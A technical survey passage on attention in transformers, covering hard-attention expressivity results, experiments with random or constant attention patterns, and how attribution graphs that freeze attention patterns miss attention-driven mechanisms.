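Theorists who study what transformers can compute often replace the softmax with a simpler rule. In unique-hard attention, the token with the highest score gets all the weight, and a fixed rule such as "take the first" breaks ties. In average-hard attention, all the tokens that tie for the highest score share the weight equally. (Many papers call this second rule saturated attention. It includes heads that attend equally to every token, which are diffuse, so it does not match the usual sense of a pattern that small score changes hardly move.)

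Freezing the attention pattern causes no error under unique-hard attention until the top-scoring token changes and all the weight moves to the new one. Average-hard attention behaves the same way when a single token has the highest score. If several tokens tie, even a tiny intervention can break the tie and make the frozen pattern badly wrong.

In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) proved that transformers with unique-hard attention cannot solve two basic problems for all input lengths. These are PARITY, which is deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones, and checking whether two kinds of brackets are correctly nested. The proof fixes a small share of the input symbols so that they attract the attention of every head. The output then depends on only a limited number of the remaining symbols, however long the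 input is. In a long enough input, some unfixed bit therefore has no effect on the output, but flipping it changes the parity, so the model must get some inputs wrong.

Unique-hard transformers can still do tasks where a single symbol can determine the answer. For example, a head can check whether a string consists entirely of ones by attending to a zero if there is one. Yang and colleagues later showed that, with masking but no other information about position, these transformers recognize exactly the star-free regular languages, a class of simple patterns that excludes PARITY.

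Average-hard attention can do more than unique-hard attention because it can take averages. With suitable position information, this lets it count and compute PARITY. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) showed that transformers with average-hard attention are strictly more powerful than those with unique-hard attention, but can do no more than circuits with a fixed number of layers whose gates can test whether enough of their inputs are on.

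Real transformers use softmax, which never gives a visible token a weight of exactly zero. Hahn also showed that under soft attention, changing one of $n$ input symbols changes any activation by at most $O(1/n)$, if the other operations are smooth and the position vectors are bounded. A soft-attention transformer can compute PARITY, but under these assumptions the difference between its "yes" and "no" outputs shrinks towards zero as inputs get longer.

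Yang, Strobl and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, worked out what it takes to get around this. Suppose the top score in an average-hard transformer is always at least $\gamma$ above any score that doesn't tie with it. If we divide the scores by a temperature $\tau$, softmax puts at most about $n e^{-\gamma/\tau}$ of its weight on the wrong tokens. So $\gamma/\tau$ has to grow at least like $\log n$, which is the gap condition for long texts again. The gaps in theorists' constructions often shrink as $1/n$ or faster, so the temperature must be very low. For the induction-head task, they use a temperature of $1/n$, which would multiply the scores by 1,000 in a text of 1,000 tokens, whereas scaling by $\log n$ would multiply them by only 6.9.

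A head can act like hard attention even when its largest weight is not close to one. *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers without Positional Encoding* (2024) considers values whose entries are all 1, 0 or −1. If the target token has more than 2/3 of the weight, the head's output is above 1/3 where the target's value has a 1, between −1/3 and 1/3 where it has a 0, and below −1/3 where it has a −1. The next MLP can then restore the exact value. In such a model, changing the pattern would have no effect after that MLP as long as the target's weight stayed above 2/3.

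### Hard attention in trained models

Hahn defended using hard attention by citing studies that found trained heads often concentrated on a few positions, with the most important heads doing so most clearly. Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, gave a reason to expect this. They found that the weights of the language model T5 kept growing during training, roughly as the square root of the number of steps. Doubling the query and key matrices quadruples every score, so growing weights push the softmax towards average-hard attention.

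To test how close trained models were to hard attention, Merrill and colleagues multiplied all of a model's parameters by 1,000, which makes its attention practically hard, and compared the internal representations before and after. The cosine similarity was at least 0.9 in the final layers of T5 and XLNet. RoBERTa reached 0.94 in its second-to-last layer but only 0.65 in its last, and BERT was lower. With random parameters, all of these models except T5 had a similarity near zero. Small language models that they trained reached 1.00.

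They then counted how many positions each head attended to in the hardened versions of some of these small models. Most heads attended to either about one position or about 41, the average number of visible tokens. This suggests that models learn both heads that select a token and heads that average.

This is weaker evidence about attention patterns than it first appears. The similarity scores compare whole representations, which also depend on the residual stream and the MLPs, so they can be high even if many attention weights have changed. Hardening a model also removes most intermediate patterns by design, since each token then gets either nothing or an equal share. The Llama measurements come from unaltered and much more recent models, whose heads do concentrate on one token. However, that token is usually the sink, and the rest of their attention is spread over the equivalent of 11 to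 14 tokens. Neither idealised rule describes such a pattern well. The head that attends from "Ivory" to "a" matches unique-hard attention better on the original prompt, but its median weight after the country is swapped is 0.27, which is somewhere in between.

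## Attention patterns that are the same for every input

Freezing a head's attention pattern on one prompt preserves the weights the head computed for that prompt. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head's frozen pattern still has its weight on "sat". A different experiment gives the head the same pattern for every prompt. That pattern could put its weight six positions back, which is right for this prompt but wrong for most others. A previous-token head would be unaffected, because its pattern is already the same for every prompt. The drop in performance therefore measures how much a model depends on adapting its patterns to the prompt.

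### Random weights and random patterns

In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained three main versions of a small Llama-style transformer. In the standard version, all the weights are trained. In Frozen-QK, the query and key matrices keep their random initial values while all the other weights are trained. In MixiT, each head has a random attention pattern that stays fixed during training and is the same for every input.

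| Task | Measure | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Accuracy | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
| k-hop induction | Accuracy | 99.99% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
| Wikitext | Log perplexity (lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Fineweb-edu | Log perplexity (lower is better) | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |
| Memorization, small models | Accuracy | 100% | 69% | 67% |
| Ten-digit addition | Accuracy | 98.58% | 100% | 100% |
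| Balanced brackets | Accuracy | 95.80% | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| Yelp review sentiment | Accuracy | 90.55% | 90.86% | 92.56% |

In the retrieval task, the model reads a list of 1 to 30 key-value pairs and then one of the keys, and must output the matching value. MixiT's accuracy of 11.24% is no better than picking a random value from the list, which would be right about 13% of the time (the average of 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/30). Frozen-QK nearly solves the task, though its accuracy falls sooner than the standard model's as the lists get longer.

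The k-hop task repeats the induction step. In "adcada", the first hop goes from the last "a" to the previous "a" and gives the "d" after it. The second hop goes from that "d" to the earlier "d" and gives "c". Here too, Frozen-QK performs nearly as well as the standard model, and MixiT fails.

On ordinary text, Frozen-QK's perplexity is 34% higher than the standard model's on Wikitext and 12% higher on Fineweb-edu. Dong and colleagues call this competitive, which describes the Fineweb-edu result better than the Wikitext one. MixiT's perplexity is 2.6 to 2.8 times the standard model's.

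The last three tasks in the table hardly need selection. Both numbers in the addition task always have ten digits, so the digits to be added are always in the same places. A review's sentiment depends on words throughout the text, and a fixed mixture can collect those.

The results were different for memorization, where the models had to store 262,144 random associations. Leaving the query and key weights untrained reduced the share they learned by 31 percentage points, but switching from Frozen-QK to constant patterns reduced it by only 2 more. A fourth version, with trained attention and random MLP weights, learned just 19% of the associations, though it scored 100% on retrieval. It had only about half as many trainable weights, but it also stored only 1.13 bits per weight, compared with 2.25 for Frozen-QK and 2.98 for the standard model. So in these small models, looking something up in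 the text depends mostly on attention, while storing facts in the weights depends mostly on the MLPs.

### Why random query and key weights still select tokens

A Frozen-QK head computes its scores from the residual stream in the usual way, so its pattern changes with the text even though $W_{QK}$ never changes. Training can't alter $W_{QK}$, but it can alter what the rest of the model writes into the stream. If we leave rotary position encoding aside, a singular value decomposition of $W_{QK}$ turns the score into

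$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_r \sigma_r\,(x_i \cdot u_r)(x_j \cdot w_r),$$

where $u_r$ and $w_r$ are pairs of directions and $\sigma_r$ is the strength of each pair. In a random matrix these directions are arbitrary, but they stay the same throughout training. The embeddings and earlier layers can therefore learn to write "this token is *cat*" along some of the $u_r$ and "the previous token was *cat*" along the matching $w_r$. The score is then high exactly where an induction head needs it. Dong and colleagues found such a two-head induction circuit in a Frozen-QK model trained on retrieval.

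Before training, the patterns are almost even. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) found that a head's average attention in the Pythia models varied between token types (vocabulary entries) by a factor of only about 1.5 at random initialization, and by more than 20 at the end of training. Random weights therefore provide a fixed way of comparing vectors that the rest of the model can learn to use, rather than patterns that are useful by themselves.

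Frozen-QK's attention patterns depend on the text, as in the standard model, but its query and key weights are not trained. Retrieval needs patterns that depend on the text but can nearly do without trained query and key weights.

The comparison with MixiT doesn't fully isolate the effect of constant patterns, because MixiT's patterns are also unusual in other ways. Each is the identity matrix plus small random numbers, with no softmax. A token's weight on itself is near 1, and in a model of width 512 with an input of 256 tokens, its weights on other tokens are typically about 0.003 in size and can be negative. Some of MixiT's loss on ordinary text may come from mixing tokens so weakly and randomly.

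Dong and colleagues also proved that a single layer with frozen random query and key weights can approximate any continuous function of bounded inputs in which no output depends on later tokens, given enough heads and a trained MLP. They argue that MixiT cannot do this because a head with a constant pattern is linear. The head is indeed linear, but the MLP after it is not. A wide enough MLP could in principle do the lookup itself, but the whole list would first have to fit into one vector.

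### Trained constant patterns

In *Synthesizer*, Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020) replaced queries and keys with a table of scores, one for each pair of positions, and passed it through the softmax. They used the same table for every input, and either trained it or left it at its random starting values.

| Patterns | English–German translation (BLEU, higher is better) | Language modelling (perplexity, lower is better) |
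|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.67 | 38.21 |
| Constant, trained | 27.27 | 40.60 |
| Constant, random | 23.89 | 50.52 |

Training the table recovered more than four fifths of what the random table lost on both tasks. However, the language-modelling data consisted of separate sentences, which give a model little earlier text to retrieve information from. Trained constant patterns performed less well on summarizing news articles, where they scored 33.10 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, against 35.77 for the standard model.

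*Deconstructing Attention* (Xue, Moosavi and Aletras, 2025) tests constant patterns in decoder-only models with about 500 million parameters. The attention heads computed queries and keys from one fixed sequence and took only the values from the input text. With such patterns in every layer, the models kept over 92% of the standard model's average accuracy on seven language-understanding tasks, but this figure overstates how well they did, because guessing already scores about 40% on these tasks. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, constant patterns scored about 2 points lower than patterns computed from the embeddings of the actual text. A version that moved no information between tokens performed close to guessing on most of the seven tasks. On these benchmarks, therefore, having some mixing between tokens matters much more than choosing which tokens to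 mix for each input.

### Averages in place of a trained model's patterns

These models learned to work with constant patterns from the start or adapted to them. A model that trained normally may rely more on selection. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, tested this on BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which read a whole text at once and do not generate it from left to right. They averaged each head's pattern over many texts, used the average for every input, and trained a small classifier on the resulting activations without changing the model. (The values still came from the current text, unlike in mean ablation, which replaces a head's whole output with an average.)

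Replacing every pattern lowered scores by 8% on average, but individual results varied considerably, as those for the base-sized RoBERTa show. The last column compares the gain over a model without attention heads before and after the replacement.

| Task | Original | Average patterns | All heads removed | Share of attention's benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 100% |
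| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 91% |
| Sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Grammatical acceptability | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 58% |
| Paraphrase | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 40% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 25% |

With averaged patterns, the paraphrase score falls from 0.85 to 0.82, while removing every head would lower it to 0.80. The task therefore keeps about 40% of the benefit of attention, though this figure is very approximate because the scores are rounded to two decimals. The two tasks that compare sentences keep the least of this benefit, while tagging and finding names keep nearly all of it, probably because the neighbouring words supply most of what they need. About 90% of the averaged patterns gave much of their weight to the token itself or its neighbours.

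Hassid and colleagues also found that replacing half of the patterns, chosen by a learned estimate of how much each head's own pattern mattered, usually reduced performance little or not at all. When all the patterns were constant, models that had performed better to begin with lost more. Performance also fell more on predicting hidden words, the task most of these models had trained on. Log perplexity rose by 1 to 1.5, which made perplexity about 3 to 4.5 times as high. Hassid and colleagues suggest that the models are too specialized in this task to adapt. Log perplexity rose by only 0.44 in ELECTRA, which had trained on a different task, but ELECTRA was already much worse at predicting hidden words and so had less performance to lose.

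### Which heads can have a constant pattern

Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, extended this work to decoder-only models and explained why the average is a natural choice. If $A$ is a head's pattern on a random text, $\bar A$ its mean and $P$ any constant pattern, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert A - P \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert A - \bar A \rVert^2 + \lVert P - \bar A \rVert^2.$$

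The second term is zero when $P$ is the mean. The first term is the head's variance, which no constant pattern can reduce. Even the best constant pattern is a poor fit for an induction head. If the token it should attend to is equally likely to be at any of 100 positions, the mean gives that token a weight of 0.01.

Li and colleagues therefore replaced the heads with the lowest variance. In a model with 124 million parameters, they did this halfway through training and let the rest of the model adapt. Perplexity ended 0.77% higher with a quarter of the heads replaced and 2.5% higher with half. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the increases were 0.51% and 2.0%. Adaptation matters, since replacing a quarter of the smaller model's heads at the very end of training raised perplexity by 8.2%.

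Most of the selected heads were in the first third of the layers, and they spread their attention more widely than other heads in the same layers. The wide spread is partly an artifact of the measure, because small weights have little room to vary. It also fits the earlier finding that a diffuse pattern barely changes when a single score changes.

Li and colleagues found that giving these heads constant patterns raised perplexity by 0.66%, while deleting the same heads in a separate set of runs raised it by 0.81%. Because the model did almost as well without the heads, the small increase from constant patterns doesn't show that they were doing something important with a constant pattern.

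After further training on recalling values from lists of 8 key-value pairs, the model with constant patterns in a quarter of its heads got 54% right on lists of 64 pairs, while the standard model got 26%. This seems to contradict Dong and colleagues, but three quarters of the heads could still select tokens, and Li and colleagues had chosen the replaced heads because their patterns varied little. The size of the advantage is also uncertain. In models from an earlier stage of training, the advantage was smaller, at 28% against 24%, and constant patterns gave no consistent benefit when Li and colleagues introduced them after the model had learned the recall task.

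### When patterns start to matter in training

Adler and colleagues looked for the point in training at which a model begins to need attention patterns that fit the context. In checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, they replaced each head's output with a prediction from corpus averages. The prediction combines the average attention from one token type to another, rescaled to sum to one over the tokens present, with the average value vector of each type. It therefore depends on which tokens are in the text but not on their order.

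Up to about training step 100, replacing the attention patterns with averaged ones barely raised the loss, although the models' loss had already fallen by more than 3 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). The increase grew soon afterwards, most sharply from steps 1,000 to 2,000, when induction heads form in these models. By the end of training, the larger models had clearly lower losses than the small one, but all three had similar losses with averaged attention. The larger models' advantage therefore came mostly from processing that depends on context.

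The replacement also averages the values, so attention patterns do not account for the whole gap. But it covered only the 1,000 most frequent token types, about 65% of positions, so a complete replacement might widen the gap. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) supports the link to patterns more directly by attributing sudden gains in language models' capabilities to the learning of attention patterns. In one of its experiments, a jump in the loss coincided with a drop in the entropy of two heads.

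### What an average score can hide

Constant patterns work when the useful tokens are always in the same places, when neighbouring words are enough, or when the task needs only a summary of the whole text. They fail when the position of the useful token depends on the content of the text, as in retrieval and induction. Tasks that compare two sentences fall in between.

Such a failure may have little effect on average perplexity because few tokens in ordinary text may depend on selection. A 0.77% increase in perplexity is an average of 0.0077 extra nats of loss per token. If all of it fell on one token in 500, the loss on each of those tokens would rise by 3.8 nats, making the model's probability for the right answer 46 times lower. A tiny increase in loss on every token could produce the same average.

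Averaging over tasks has the same problem. Dong and colleagues' larger models all scored 100% on memorization and modular addition. Across those two tasks plus ten-digit addition, balanced brackets and Yelp reviews, MixiT averages 97.7% and the standard transformer 97.0%. A benchmark of these five tasks would rank MixiT first, although MixiT cannot look up a value in a list.

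## Attribution graphs computed with fixed patterns and what they leave out

Anthropic's circuit tracing, which Ameisen and colleagues published in March 2025, is the most prominent method that freezes attention patterns at their values on a single prompt. It produces an attribution graph for that prompt, in which each edge gives the linear effect of one feature on another.

### From transcoders to a local replacement model

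The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen and colleagues trained such transcoders for Claude Haiku 3.5 and for a small research model with 18 layers. The largest one for the small model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token on average, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token on average, and an error of 21.7%.

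Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model whose heads still compute their own patterns, but from a residual stream that now contains the transcoder's errors. For the small model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. Barez and colleagues present this as a match on only about half of the prompts, which makes the result look slightly worse than it is, because the test excluded easy tokens and covered only those that the original model had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

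To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues turn this into a local replacement model. They add an error term at every layer and position and freeze the original model's attention patterns and normalization divisors. All activations and logits then equal those of the original, and the only nonlinearity left is the threshold at which each feature switches on.

This exact match is no evidence that the transcoder is good. A transcoder that always output zero would also match exactly, because the error terms would contain the entire MLP output. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore separates reconstruction, which is how closely a transcoder matches the MLP outputs, from replacement, which is how well the whole model works with the transcoders in place. It found that the transcoders' reconstruction errors were within the range of errors for substitutes built from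 the model's own neurons, but the transcoders distorted the model's predictions much more.

### What an edge measures

The graph has four kinds of node: token embeddings, active features, error terms and output logits. Let $z_s$ be the activation of a source feature, $d_s$ the vector it writes to the residual stream, and $r_t$ the vector with which a target feature reads the stream. The edge between them is

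$$E_{s \to t} = z_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{p} r_t^\top\, \pi_p\, d_s.$$

The sum runs over all paths $p$ from the source's layer and position to the target's. At each layer, a path either stays in the residual stream, which changes nothing, or passes through a head, which multiplies the vector by $A_{ij} W_{OV}$. The matrix $\pi_p$ is the product of these steps. (The formula omits the recorded normalization divisors, and a cross-layer feature writes a different vector at each layer, so its edge also adds up the paths that start at each of them.)

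Suppose that a feature on the token "Digital" has an activation of 4, and that one attention layer separates it from a target feature at the last token. Two heads attend from the last token to "Digital", with weights of 0.6 and 0.1. If the heads' OV circuits turn the source's vector into 0.5 and −1.0 along the target's reading direction, the edge is

$$4 \times (0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times (-1.0)) = 0.8.$$

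If the first head's weight had been 0.3, the same feature with the same activation would have had an edge of only 0.2. The frozen pattern therefore affects every edge between tokens, although the graph has no node for it.

The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, but a single backward pass from the target sums over all of them when the attention patterns, normalization divisors and MLP outputs are detached. The weights of the edges into a feature sum exactly to its input before the threshold is applied.

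A raw graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues prune it by a measure of influence that includes indirect paths. They take the absolute value of every edge, rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to one, multiply the edges along each path, and add up the products for all paths from one node to another. With the default settings, pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

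### Earlier feature circuits and later uses

The core of the method appeared earlier in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024), which used transcoders that each cover a single layer and computed how much one feature contributes to another. When both features are at the same token and the contribution passes only through the residual stream, it equals the source feature's activation times a dot product that is the same for every prompt. A contribution through an attention head also includes the attention weight as a factor, which the paper treated as fixed.

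Dunefsky and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small without looking at the text that activated the features they were studying. For one feature, the graph showed contributions from an opening bracket, a surname, a year and a semicolon. They guessed that the feature fires on semicolons inside citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", then confirmed this by checking the text. To make this guess, they only needed to know which tokens the heads had copied from. They nevertheless listed the fixed patterns as a limitation, and suggested extending transcoders to the computation of attention patterns.

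Ge and colleagues, who built similar linear graphs in the same year, already had a second stage for analyzing attention patterns. After tracing an output through the OV circuits and transcoders, they picked out the important attention weights and traced the scores behind them to pairs of features. Ameisen and colleagues added cross-layer features, error nodes and a pruning method that considers the whole graph, but left this second stage for future work.

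Ameisen and colleagues also wanted weights between features that would hold across all prompts, but they could define them only for paths through the residual stream. Paths through heads depend on the attention weights, so including them would require explaining what determines where each head attends.

Other researchers soon applied the method to open models. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a free implementation for models with up to 14 billion parameters, and warned that circuits found this way often miss features relevant to attention. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) froze the attention patterns of Gemma 3 4B, which takes images as well as text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) did the same for an image-generation model.

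Hanna and Ameisen used the method on Qwen-3 models, where computing a graph took from a few seconds to a minute or two. Besides the "a" or "an" prompts, they studied rhyming couplets. After the line "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". As it neared the end of this second line, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" made it attend back to the end of the first, where "end of line" features were active. The attention heads then copied features for the "-ayed" sound, which led to "laid".

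The edges of an attribution graph can show only the copying of the rhyme, so Hanna and Ameisen had to show separately that the two kinds of line-end feature direct the model's attention. Their circuit diagram adds this link to the edges found by the attribution method.

### How well the graphs predict interventions

The local replacement model has the right outputs by construction, so Ameisen and colleagues tested it by changing something and comparing the consequences.

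In one test, they ablated each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much the features downstream of it changed. The influence of one feature on another, computed from the graph, had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. A Spearman correlation compares rankings, so the graphs predicted fairly well which effects would be large. But influence has no sign and the test used absolute effects, so the test doesn't show whether the graphs correctly distinguish excitation from inhibition.

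In another test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the residual stream at one token in both the local replacement model and the original, then compared how the later layers responded. One layer after the change, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalized squared error of exactly 0.4, so the replacement model's responses may have been about the right size at that point. For the largest transcoder, the similarity after one layer ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8, depending on where and how they made the change.

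The errors compounded over further layers. The direction of the response gradually became less accurate, but its size could be wildly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization divisors caused this. In the original model, the divisor grows with the residual stream and so limits the size of the response, but in the local replacement model it stays fixed.

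The figure of 0.8 does not include the error from freezing attention, because Ameisen and colleagues froze the attention patterns of the original model too, according to a footnote. In the three-token example, if a change to the residual stream only raises B's score from 1 to 2, the real head's output falls by 0.170. A test with the pattern frozen in both models misses this drop, since neither output changes and the two agree perfectly.

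The ablation test probably has the same gap, since Ameisen and colleagues say they generally fix patterns in perturbation experiments. The 50% match between the replacement model and the original does come from heads that compute their own patterns, but those heads were responding to transcoder errors at every layer, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the mismatch came from attention. None of the published numbers measures the error a frozen pattern introduces when someone changes a feature.

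### Prompts where the graph misses the main step

Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which fixed patterns make their graphs "essentially useless". The simplest is induction. They gave Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The graph has edges from features for the token "Sally" to features that promote saying "Sally", and to the "Sally" logit. These edges indicate that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier.

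That is true, but it leaves out why the model copied "Sally" and not "visiting" or "sad". The match between the two occurrences of "Aunt" acts only through the queries and keys, so the graph has no edge for it. If we changed the first "Aunt" to "Uncle", a model relying on induction would be much less likely to output "Sally". The frozen graph would predict almost no difference, because the head would still copy from the same place. Researchers had explained this mechanism in two-layer models four years earlier, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that one could see their result as a regression.

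A reader can guess the missing part for induction, but this is harder for a multiple-choice question. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and the model answered B. In the graph, the answer comes mainly from a feature that is active on the tokens after "(B)", along with a direct path from the letter "B". The graph doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was right.

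On further investigation they found three features that seem to fire on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. Their hypothesis is that the features attract the attention of heads at the answer position, which then copy the letter. They also mention an alternative for the direct path, in which the model marks "B" and "1945" as belonging together and uses the mark to find the letter. The graph fits both accounts equally well, since both end with a head copying "B". (Kamath and colleagues later examined both the "Aunt Sally" and the multiple-choice prompts by attributing attention scores to pairs of features.)

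The third case is less obvious because the graph looks complete. The small model continued "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" connects to the output through features for saying its first letter in the right position. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for one of these words, the features for its initial weakened as expected. But "National" has almost no influence on the logit.

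They suspect that "National" acts mainly on attention patterns. This makes sense, because the model has to work out that "N" stands for the first word and that the next letter should come from the second. A simpler possibility is that the model has little further use for "National" because the "N" is already written. The graph is consistent with both explanations, since a feature that does nothing and a feature that only directs attention both have edges near zero. One could test them by replacing "National" with another word beginning with N, and then with a word beginning with a different letter, letting the model recompute its patterns each time.

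A missing edge is therefore weak evidence that a token doesn't matter. Even a strong edge may misrepresent a feature's overall effect, since the feature can add to a logit through the values while drawing attention away from tokens that would have added more.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Haiku and estimated that it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. Attention is only one reason it failed on the rest. For a request to write malware in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, which have no incoming edges and no interpretation. In other cases the explanation depended on a feature staying inactive, but by default the graphs include only active features. Neither paper estimates how many of the failures come from attention.

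### Edges that an intervention can hardly contradict

Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a set of hypotheses and test them by intervening on features in the original model. They point out that part of this test is close to circular.

In their standard procedure, constrained patching, they choose a range of layers and calculate what the MLP outputs in that range would be with the feature changed. They then run the model with the MLP outputs fixed at those values and the attention patterns fixed at their original values. Within the range, the change can travel only through the residual stream and the OV circuits, the same paths the edge weight sums over.

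In the earlier example, where the edge from "Digital" is 0.8, reversing the source feature's activation from 4 to −4 with the pattern frozen must change its contribution to the target from 0.8 to −0.8, a drop of 1.6. We would see this drop even if the feature worked differently in the unconstrained model. For example, the feature might also increase the first head's attention to "Digital", so that reversing it halved that head's weight from 0.6 to 0.3. Without the frozen pattern, the feature's contribution would then fall to −0.2, a drop of only 1.0, and the head would also copy half as much of everything else at that token.

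Ameisen and colleagues say that when patterns are frozen, experiments are nearly forced to confirm direct effects, and are guaranteed to if the patched range ends at the layer where the target feature reads the residual stream. The experiments therefore mainly test indirect effects. Suppose feature A excites feature B in the graph, B excites feature C, and C promotes a word. Inhibiting A weakens B "for free", in their words, but the effects on C and the word could differ from what the graph predicts.

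According to Lindsey and colleagues, they could do so because mechanisms missing from the graph overwhelm the direct effect, or because the later steps exist only in the replacement model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual output. For example, Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They suppressed the features for Texas and amplified features for California that they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9% and that of "Sacramento" rose to 30%, a result that the definition of an edge does not guarantee.

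Two other choices make agreement easier. Ameisen and colleagues tried several ranges of layers for each group of features and reported the one that reduced the logit the most. They also often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal values before the output changed much, possibly because the features capture only part of the mechanism. Both choices are reasonable for testing whether an effect exists, but they make the experiments poor evidence of its normal size.

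Knock-on effects test the transcoders, because the later MLPs can respond in ways the graph did not predict. They do not test the frozen patterns as long as the experiment keeps the original patterns, because every effect then passes through the same attention weights as in the graph. A feature that matters only because it changes where a head attends will appear to have no effect, both in the graph and in the experiment meant to check it.

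### The case for two separate steps

Following Elhage and colleagues, Ameisen and colleagues deliberately freeze the patterns and leave the question of how they form to a second step. This makes the edges exact, and computing them takes little compute. It also means that a graph that doesn't explain attention can still be correct about what it covers. For example, the "Sally" in the output did come from the earlier "Sally".

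On many prompts, the model's answer does not depend much on how the attention patterns form. One of the most detailed case studies is Haiku's addition of 36 and 59. Some features at the equals sign track the last digits, others track the approximate size of the sum, and together they produce 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, keeping the tens digit but changing the ones. The heads have to bring both numbers to the equals sign, but the numbers are always in the same places in prompts of this form, so finding them should take little content-based selection. Similarly, constant patterns were enough for ten-digit addition in the small models of Dong and colleagues. The graph shows well how the features at the equals sign combine, which is the part that needs explaining.

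However, the successful case studies can't show how often this holds, because Ameisen and colleagues say they concentrated on examples where attention was not the crux. They suspect that it is the crux on a wide variety of other prompts. Likely candidates are retrieving information from a long document and answering from a list of options.

The division also works only if both steps are done, and explaining attention is the harder one. An OV edge connects one source feature to one target, but an attention score depends on the query and the key together, so it has to be explained in terms of pairs of features. With about a hundred active features at each token, a single score between two tokens involves about 10,000 pairs, and several heads may jointly attend to the same place.

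## Freezing or recomputing the pattern in patching and ablation

We can detect a feature that matters only because it redirects attention by running the experiment with frozen patterns, repeating it with recomputed patterns, and comparing the results. We don't have to explain any attention scores first. The results depend on where in the head we intervene and how much of the rest of the model we allow to respond.

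### Where to intervene in a head

Suppose that in a second prompt the token at C has a score of 1 instead of 0 and a value of 0 instead of −1. The table shows what happens to the three-token example, whose original output was 0.575, when we patch from that prompt at different points. The query is the same in both prompts, so the query row uses a query twice as long.

| What we replace | What the head recomputes | New output |
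|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at C | C's key, value and score, all the weights, the output | 0.576 |
| Query | All the scores and weights, the output | 0.851 |
| Key at C | C's score, all the weights, the output | 0.364 |
| Value at C | The output | 0.665 |
| Score of C | All the weights, the output | 0.364 |
| Weight of C only | The output | 0.453 |
| Output | Nothing | 0.576 |

Patching the key and patching the value at C each have a substantial effect, but these effects happen to cancel when we patch the residual stream, so the token seems to hardly matter. If we freeze the pattern, patching the residual stream gives 0.665, the same as patching the value, while patching the query, the key or the score has no effect.

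Patching the key and patching the score give the same result here because the example has only one query position. In a longer text, patching the key changes the token's score at every later position, while patching a score affects only one pair of positions. Patching a single weight is riskier because the weights then sum to 1.122, which softmax could never produce. Replacing the whole row of weights avoids this and gives 0.364.

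In a real model, the residual stream at C also feeds the other heads, the MLP and all later layers. To test its effect on one head, we have to give that head its own edited copy of the stream.

### Direct and total effects

We also have to decide whether the rest of the model recomputes after the change. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) use definitions from causal inference. The total effect of changing a component is the change in the output when all later components recompute. The direct effect is the change that reaches the output directly, with all other components held at their original values. To calculate the direct effect of an attention or MLP layer on a logit, they pass the layer's output through the unembedding and keep the final normalization divisor at its recorded value. The same calculation works for a single head.

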